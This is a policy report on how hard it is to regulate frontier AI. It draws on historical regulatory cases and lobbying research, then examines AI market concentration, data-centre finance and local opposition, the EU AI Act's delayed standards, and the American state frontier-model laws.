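Resources were a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison. The figure was 47 per cent for campaign contributions and 45 per cent for high-level allies in government. In the published version of the book (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues attribute less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure to resources.

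One reason is that rich interests often fight each other. Another is that they recruit poorer allies. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign against a telephone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to join the campaign. Since everyone on a side wins or loses together, such alliances weaken any link between an organisation's wealth and its success.

Existing policy had a much clearer advantage. Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Bills in Washington normally fail, so a failed bill is weak evidence that a governance window has closed. For a new technology, existing policy usually means no rules, so this advantage helps the companies until a rule takes effect, and then it protects the rule.

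Resources had some effect. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had a 76 per cent chance of success over two years when their resource advantage over opponents was at the 20th percentile, and a 94 per cent chance when it was at the 80th. The president's position mattered more. Defenders' chance of success fell from 88 to 29 per cent if the administration wanted change. The study could not measure victories that companies had won years earlier and that were already part of existing policy.

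Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile these findings with evidence that interest groups do affect policy. It argues that the positions of a few entrenched groups matter even though the two sides' total spending cancels out. That may be right, but in the 98-issue study, a side did no better when it included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies.

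Campaign contributions present a similar puzzle, because they are small compared with what they appear to buy. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compares the roughly $3 billion that candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent in the 2000 elections with the $2 trillion the federal government spent that year. One estimate implied that $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 had secured more than $5 billion in benefits over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar. If such returns were available, far more companies would contribute, yet 40 per cent of the *Fortune* 500 did not even have a political action committee, the fund through which companies gave to candidates. The paper concludes that most giving is better understood as consumption, something people do because they enjoy taking part in politics. Only one in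 four of the earlier studies it reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

### Why heavy lobbying can mark an open window

Companies choose when to lobby, so a simple comparison of spending and results can mislead. Suppose Congress considers twenty bills to regulate an industry. Ten have no chance, and the companies ignore them. The other ten would each have a 70 per cent chance of passing without lobbying, so the companies lobby hard and reduce that chance to 50 per cent. On average, five of the heavily lobbied bills pass and none of the ignored ones do. The lobbying has stopped two laws, but the simple comparison would show that bills passed only when companies lobbied hard against them.

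There is good evidence that groups spend more on lobbying when they have an opportunity to influence policy. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, review the research and find broad agreement that lobbying rises when an issue is prominent or the stakes are high. In 38 American states, for example, it rose by 19 per cent when legislatures were writing budgets. Budgets follow a calendar, so the increase is unlikely to mean lobbyists had just become more powerful. Similarly, more British railway companies joined their association in 1873, as Parliament debated new controls.

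De Figueiredo and Richter also cite a finding that a company that lobbied one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next. So once this signal appears, it tends to stay whether or not the window is closing. They warn that isolating the effect of lobbying on policy is extremely hard. Seven years later, *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2020) still listed lobbying's influence on which policies governments adopt among the field's main unresolved problems.

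What companies want, who opposes them and which side the government is on probably predict difficulty better than the size of the companies' campaign. In 1844 the size of the old railway companies' campaign was less informative than their requests for delay and exemptions, and than Peel's earlier statement to the Commons that earlier investors deserved special consideration. Official support does not guarantee that a bill will pass, however, as the failure of the recombinant DNA bills showed.

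### When the public is paying attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains business influence differently in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which examined the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters seldom follow the rules on takeovers. Organised managers largely got the rules they wanted because they could lobby and legislators deferred to their expertise, rather than because of campaign donations. On this account, companies lose much of that advantage when voters start to care.

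A scandal can make voters care about regulation. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, tested this with almost 4,000 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read press coverage of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Others read a neutral article about a retailer. The scandal coverage raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36 per cent before the experiment to 50 per cent afterwards. The experiment shows that a scandal can change opinions, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that the change is enough to pass a law.

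A scandal or accident usually leads to new rules only if somebody already has a proposal ready. In the podcast interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) asked Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee about scandals that had led to new rules. Lobbyists were weakening Europe's data protection law in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies had worked with American intelligence, and European legislators then strengthened the law. In California, a property developer was already campaigning for a privacy referendum when the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and the state legislature hurried to pass its own law. The Armagh accident of 1889 fits this pattern, because railway inspectors had spent decades recommending the safety measures that were adopted after it.

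Other scandals changed little. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning American media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed the dishonesty of its founder, so no common demand for new rules emerged. Lee accepted that the average effect across all scandals might be small. Legislators can also weaken reforms later, as Congress did in 2018 when it loosened its post-crisis banking law.

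Public attention does not always work against companies. In 1928 radio listeners protested against limits on network programmes, which helped the networks. Recombinant DNA received plenty of attention in 1977, but the bills to regulate research on it still failed. In the 98-issue study, policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues with the most media and government attention and on 21 of the other 64. Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between attention and policy change across their four levels of attention, though the pattern is consistent with Culpepper's theory. They also note that reporters may cover an issue more when they expect policy to change. Culpepper's theory is therefore most convincing when the public wants the rule and legislators already have a draft.

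### Car safety in 1966 and CFCs in 1987

The five cases may give a distorted picture because people remember technologies that caused long political fights. Car safety and CFCs, which are outside the set, provide a rough check on whether concentration and entrenchment usually prevent regulation.

In 1966 General Motors sold about half of all new cars in the United States. That share alone would add about 2,500 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, well above the level that now counts as highly concentrated. Americans owned more than 70 million cars, and roads and suburbs depended on them. Congress nevertheless passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year with no votes against it. Scandal had weakened the industry. Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's safety record, in November 1965, and in March 1966 the president of General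 Motors apologised to senators after the company had private detectives investigate Nader.

The first federal standards applied only to cars built from January 1968. Later rules were harder to make. Regulators proposed automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969, but it became compulsory in all new cars only about twenty years later. The unanimous votes of 1966 were therefore not proof that the industry could no longer resist regulation.

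Millions of refrigerators and air conditioners depended on CFCs, chemicals also used in foams and aerosol sprays. A few large companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's supply. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption by the end of the century, and they later moved the deadline for an almost complete phase-out up to 1996. Households could keep the refrigerators they had. American producers had also accepted international limits in principle in 1986, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes.

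In both cases, concentration and lock-in were false alarms, and both cases support the finding that a rule is easier to make if it spares equipment already in use. They cannot show how often regulation succeeds in entrenched industries, because both are famous successes. Estimating that would require a list of entrenched industries chosen without knowing which ones governments had managed to regulate.

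### The best combination, and how little five cases prove

The combination that best predicted difficulty was a growing stock of equipment that a particular rule would strand or oblige the state to buy, and organised opposition from the companies that would lose by the rule. Both signals were present before Parliament exempted existing railways from purchase in 1844 and before CBS's colour television system failed. A large installed base was much less of an obstacle when the companies expected to gain from the change, as the southern railroads did when they changed their gauge.

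This combination gave eight years' warning on the British railways and about two in television. It gave none for section 230 or the court rulings of 1897, and the recombinant DNA bills failed even though it was absent. It was also fitted to these cases afterwards, and nobody has yet used it to predict a new one.

A perfect record in five cases would prove little. A signal that was right 55 per cent of the time would be right in all five cases about one time in twenty. If four such signals were independent, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one had a perfect record by luck. They are not independent, because companies with more money at stake also lobby more. None of the four signals came close to a perfect record, even though the dates in the table come from histories written by people who knew how each case had ended.

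## Frontier AI: market concentration and infrastructure

Frontier AI looks highly concentrated or moderately competitive, depending on which part of the industry is measured. One company makes most of the world's AI chips, three dominate cloud computing, and a few build the most capable models. As in the historical cases, the significance of these figures depends on which rules governments might want to make.

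### Chips

AI chips differ greatly in power, so *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts them in terms of a widely used model, the Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

Nvidia made roughly 60 per cent of that total. Google's own chips came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or just under 20 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Together the two companies contribute about 4,000 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, more than twice the level that counts as highly concentrated. But Google has kept most of its chips in its own data centres. If Google's chips are excluded, Nvidia's share rises to 75 per cent, which alone contributes 5,625 points. Excluding them became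 harder to justify once Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026.

The supply chain has fewer firms further upstream. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia also depends on a few customers, with four or five accounting for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, which cites the company's disclosures.

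### Cloud computing and who owns the chips

Most AI developers rent their computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Those shares add 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the three companies' joint share had reached 67 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. That would add about 1,500 points if it were split equally among them, and more if it were not.

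The many smaller providers add little to the index. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had entered the top ten with quarterly revenue of just over $1.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That is little more than 1 per cent of the $119 billion market. The full index for cloud computing is therefore probably between 1,500 and 1,800.

Amazon, the market leader, has been losing share even as the leading group grows. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's share fell by three points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

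Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of concentration in AI infrastructure than cloud revenue, which also includes ordinary storage and databases. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 per cent. The five contribute between 1,150 and 1,700 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, depending on how the other four divided their 46 per cent.

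The best-known AI developers own much less computing power than the cloud companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, served other cloud customers or belonged to Chinese companies. A rule for owners of large data centres would therefore apply first to the cloud companies, while a rule for developers of frontier models would apply to their customers.

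### Frontier models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models sold to the public. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,800. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 12 per cent for Anthropic, 50 per cent for OpenAI and 7 per cent for Google, so the leading supplier changed within two years.

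Consumers favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, estimated that ChatGPT received about 87 per cent of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025. A year later its share was about 65 per cent, and Google's Gemini had about 21 per cent.

| Market | Largest shares | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold to the end of 2025 | Nvidia 60%, Google just under 20% | 4,000 |
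| The same, without Google's chips | Nvidia 75% | Over 5,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure, second quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google 67% together | 1,500–1,800 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four others 46% together | 1,150–1,700, plus small owners |
| Business spending on language models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800 |
| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 21% | 4,700 |

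A lawyer could use this table to argue that the market is a monopoly or that it is competitive, depending on the row chosen, as both sides tried to do with social media in the Meta case. The index also counts companies as independent, although some own parts of others. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google also competes with it. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that such cross-holdings distort competition and could spread one company's failure to the others.

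Venture funding is concentrated as well. Crunchbase, a database of start-up investment, counted about $202 billion for AI companies in 2025, roughly half of all venture funding worldwide. About $80 billion of that went to companies that build general-purpose models. These figures show how much money a new competitor might need, though they measure investment rather than market power.

### Evidence that the leaders may not last

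Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A company with secure market power would not normally cut prices that fast. However, that figure is for a fixed level of quality, and customers who always want the newest model have saved much less.

Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and run, and the best are only some months behind the American leaders. Because the downloads are free, these models' share of spending understates how much they are used. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, suggest that demand for centralised computing may fall and leave a surplus of data centres, like the surplus of fibre-optic cable in the early 2000s. They point to Chinese developers such as Z.ai,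 which are making very capable models smaller and cheaper to run, and to models that run on people's own phones.

New models also make old ones less valuable within months, which leaves little time to recover the cost of training. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, expresses doubt that the leading developers will ever be sustainably profitable and proposes turning them into national laboratories if investors abandon them. But the short life of models can also protect the leaders, because a challenger that catches up has to pay for the next model almost immediately.

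The evidence fits an industry in which a few companies lead at any time but have to keep spending to maintain their lead. Their position is less secure than that of a railway that controls the only route through a valley. A regulator would have only a few companies to supervise at a time, though which companies those are may change.

### Spending, electricity and debt

Schneier and Sanders put American companies' spending on data centres in 2026 at about $750 billion. Most of it comes from a handful of firms. At the start of the year, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion.

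The chips already sold needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Servers, cooling and other equipment can roughly double a data centre's demand. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030.

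Companies increasingly borrow to build AI infrastructure. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. In October the Bank had already counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued during the year (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). The higher figure presumably covers more borrowers and more kinds of debt.

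Bonds are only part of what the largest cloud companies have promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans. That figure is the total of their obligations, and they would lose only part of it if demand fell short of their expectations.

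In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place was becoming more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for instance, a company helps finance a data centre, sells it equipment and then rents its computing power. If the data centre fails, that company can lose as an investor, a supplier and a customer at once. The Bank also found that effects on wider markets had been limited so far.

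### Comparison with the railway boom

American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. AI spending of three-quarters of a trillion dollars is about 2.4 per cent of that. Economic historians who use B. R. Mitchell's estimates of British railway spending usually put its peak, in 1847, at around 7 per cent of national income. By this measure, the AI boom is about a third as large as the railway boom at its height.

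The comparison is rough because some of the American money goes to sites abroad, much of it buys imported chips, and the figures for Victorian national income are later reconstructions. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, while a railway cutting could last a century. A year of AI spending therefore leaves less behind than the same share of GDP spent on railways, although the buildings, power lines and generating plants it pays for will last for decades.

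Parliament exempted existing railway lines from state purchase three years before railway investment peaked at about 7 per cent of GDP, so regulation may become hard before investment reaches that level.

### Which rules would strand the investment

A law requiring developers to test models, report accidents or protect their systems from theft would leave almost every chip usable. A limit on the size of training runs would idle some machines for a time, but their owners could use many of them to answer customers' questions. A halt to construction would be far more expensive, because companies would still have land, power contracts and orders for equipment they could not install.

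Debt makes even mild rules cost a developer more than its equipment alone would suggest. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $20 billion a year for computing power, and a new law makes it wait 90 days before releasing a model. It owes about $5 billion for those 90 days whether or not the model is earning anything. Its actual loss would be smaller because it could keep selling its older models, but a company that had borrowed expecting to grow rapidly would still have reason to fight the delay.

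In the historical cases, the combination of stranded equipment and organised opposition best predicted difficulty in regulating. Limits on construction or a long pause in AI development could clearly strand equipment, but testing and reporting rules, which resemble Britain's railway safety law of 1889, are much less likely to do so.

### Dependence and switching

Use of AI has spread faster than reliance on it. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but only 10 per cent used it every day. At the end of 2025, fewer than one in five American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it. Surveys like these do not distinguish a person who occasionally asks AI for help with an email from an office that could no longer process its invoices without it, so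 they are a poor measure of how disruptive a restriction would be.

Governments have become customers as well. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1. An agency that builds its procedures around a nearly free service may find it hard to give up when the price rises, or when another part of the government wants to restrict the supplier.

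Changing models is technically easy for many business customers, because the large cloud companies offer models from several developers, including downloadable ones, and customers can often switch without moving their data. But in a Menlo Ventures survey in mid-2025, only 11 per cent of teams building with language models had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had not changed models. Market shares shifted a great deal over the same period, so much of the movement probably came from new customers and new projects.

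Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, expects switching AI providers to get harder. According to PYMNTS, he identifies data, computing power and models as the points where a few companies could close off a market they had built on openness. An AI agent that has learned an office's files, permissions and habits would be harder to replace than a chatbot. An online essay, *How Big Tech Becomes Ungovernable*, goes further and argues that technology companies gain power irreversibly by spreading into many activities at once, because expanding is easy for them while leaving is hard for users and governments. "Irreversibly" is too strong, since Congress restored control over railroad rates after losing it, but it is easier for the companies to expand than for users and governments to leave.

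Dependence on one supplier also has different consequences from dependence on AI in general. If customers can switch easily, a government can penalise or suspend one developer without much disruption, but switching does not help when a rule applies to every developer. The Bank of England is concerned about a version of this problem in finance, where many firms now rely on the same technologies and providers, so a single failure could affect them all.

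### The sell-off after the November elections

Many people outside the technology industry have a financial stake in AI through their retirement savings. At the end of 2025 the seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index that many pension funds follow. Someone with $100,000 in retirement savings, 60 per cent of it in an S&P 500 fund, would have had about $20,000 in those seven companies, and would have lost about $2,000 if their shares had fallen by 10 per cent. A legislator considering a strict rule has to think about millions of such voters, as well as tax revenue and the effect of lower investment on growth.

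The elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, showed how quickly these losses could appear. The next day the Dow Jones index rose 3 per cent, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). But shares in Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14 per cent, and shares in Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment to data centres, fell 13 per cent. On 5 November the losses spread, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent, losing $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times, 2026, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*).

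The pattern of losses suggests that investors were mainly worried about data-centre construction. The chip maker AMD fell 17 per cent and Nvidia 9 per cent, while Amazon and Alphabet, which buy the chips, each fell 2.2 per cent. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could threaten about 30 per cent of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

Politics was only one of the causes. AI shares had been falling since early October, higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow, and the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm had just reported disappointing results. It would also be odd for investors to take a day to react to an election result, although the first day's losses among electricity and equipment suppliers suggest that some reacted at once.

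A fall in share prices can deter regulators even without lobbying, and companies can also cite it when they lobby. Peel cited investors' alarm when he argued against Morrison's railway bill in 1836. Officials today have similar reasons for caution. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy as well as threatening financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

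There is little sign yet that the sell-off has had this effect. Later in November, several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Some analysts argued that political resistance might help by gradually deflating an AI bubble. That is an argument for acting early, because a government that waits until more pensions and loans depend on continued growth will face a larger loss when it acts.

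### Large sites and few suppliers as points of control

The industry's concentration and physical size also give governments something to regulate. Nobody can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. It needs land, permits, water, a grid connection and chips from a very small number of suppliers.

The United States has used the chip supply in this way since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to Nvidia, the dominant company in the most concentrated part of the industry, and the government paid no compensation. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the government extended the controls to its H20 chip. By the tests of reach and price, the controls successfully regulated a concentrated market. Their survival is more doubtful because Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under earlier limits, smugglers moved an unknown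 number of chips, and the government later allowed some sales to resume.

Towns and counties also use planning permission to control data centre construction. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Legislators in 14 states introduced moratorium bills, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). By September, New York had begun the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres.

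Opponents of data centers can delay projects more easily than they can get them cancelled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 projects cancelled because of community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects were worth about $64 billion, but companies would have spent that over several years, so subtracting it from one year's investment is misleading.

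Voters went further in November, choosing restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt centre could run roughly 18,000 H100 chips, about 0.1 per cent of the world's total, assuming 700 watts for each chip and about as much again for servers and cooling.

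Schneier and Sanders doubt that local opposition gives the public much control. They find that it succeeds mostly against speculative, early-stage projects that might never have been built anyway. When officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it. The Trump administration has also indicated that it may override state objections or offer federal land. Schneier and Sanders think AI companies can withstand losing many planning disputes, and may prefer them to a debate about how much economic and political power the companies should have.

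The Saline case supports them and also shows how small a town's legal budget is next to a developer's. However, they wrote in July, before the November ballots and most of the cancellations that Relae counted. According to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, towns have also begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. This makes it harder for a developer to sue over a particular refusal.

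Local data-centre bans, like Gladstone's 1844 purchase option, apply only to what companies have not yet built, so Ohio's more than 200 working data centres can keep operating. The bans also put no conditions on the models that companies train in data centres, and a developer blocked in one town can apply in another.

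## Frontier AI: technical standards and competing laws

Laws regulating AI models, rather than the data centres they run in, have come mainly from the European Union and a few American states. The EU left many details to technical standards, which were so late that it postponed part of its law in July 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law, and much of the American debate is about whether states could still set stricter rules if it did.

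### How a standard becomes a legal duty

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider must give the system an "appropriate" level of accuracy and reduce its remaining risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what engineers should do. Their documents become harmonised standards once the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

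Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified men and 9 per cent of qualified women. It would fail a standard that allowed a gap of up to two percentage points but pass one that only required the provider to measure and record the gap, even though the wording of the Act would be the same in both cases.

Companies may ignore a standard and prove compliance another way, but that usually costs more. For example, a provider of biometric identification that has fully applied the harmonised standards can assess its own system, while one that hasn't must pay an outside body to do it.

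The Commission and the courts have the final say on the standards. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, and if the standards organisations produce nothing usable, it can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so judges can interpret them.

### Who writes the European standards

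A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies send delegations and vote, while consumer groups and trade unions can only comment. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society.

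Employers usually pay for the time their staff spend on a committee, which favours large companies. But the count doesn't show who won the arguments, and the companies on the committee may want different things. A stricter standard, for instance, would benefit a firm that sells testing services more than a firm that has to pass the tests.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date and expected to continue into 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed shortcuts, such as having small groups finish six late drafts and skipping a second formal vote if the first succeeded. The first draft, on how a provider should manage quality, went out for public comment that month. The subject was new and difficult enough to explain the delay even if nobody stalled.

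### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a package called the digital omnibus. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, or by final deadlines if it had not. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. They agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

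| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

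The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says that legislators wanted companies to have the standards before the obligations began. In 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, so the official reasons may not have been the only ones.

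A settled standard can be a sign that a governance window is closing, but here the lack of a standard delayed the law, because legislators had made compliance depend on having one. Providers can usually update their software, so a new AI standard is unlikely to make millions of customers' machines useless, as the CBS colour system would have done.

The delay also affects the law's reach, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling the same model without extra certification. The omnibus gives companies another 16 months to qualify their hiring and credit software for this exemption. Britain's Parliament similarly exempted existing railways in 1844, but companies redesign software far more often than they rebuild railways, so software should lose its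 exemption sooner. The exemption may also tempt some providers to leave old designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Although the omnibus weakened some provisions, it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover.

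### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

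No harmonised standard existed for these duties either, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, drawing on comments from about a thousand participants. They finished it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The law still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

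The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Under the omnibus, companies may still use it to show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can no longer formally approve it and make it valid across the EU. The Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. This part of the law started roughly on time without a finished standard, which suggests that the high-risk rules could have relied on a similar stopgap. The comparison is imperfect, because a few well-funded developers can interpret a general code more easily than the thousands of firms that sell high-risk systems.

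### American and international standards

American standards for AI are mostly voluntary. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published an optional framework for managing AI risks. International bodies published a standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, the same year. The European committee JTC 21 wrote its own standard for quality management, partly because the international one concentrates on an organisation's own aims and risks, while the AI Act is meant to protect other people.

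Voluntary practice can still become law in the United States. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish such frameworks and to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

The federal government is also writing tests. In June 2026 President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new frontier models. NIST, the National Security Agency and other agencies had until 1 August to set up classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The results determine which models count as "covered frontier" models. Outsiders can't check the threshold in a classified test, which would be a more serious problem if the reviews were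 compulsory.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about what 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. All these developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

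New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in May 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

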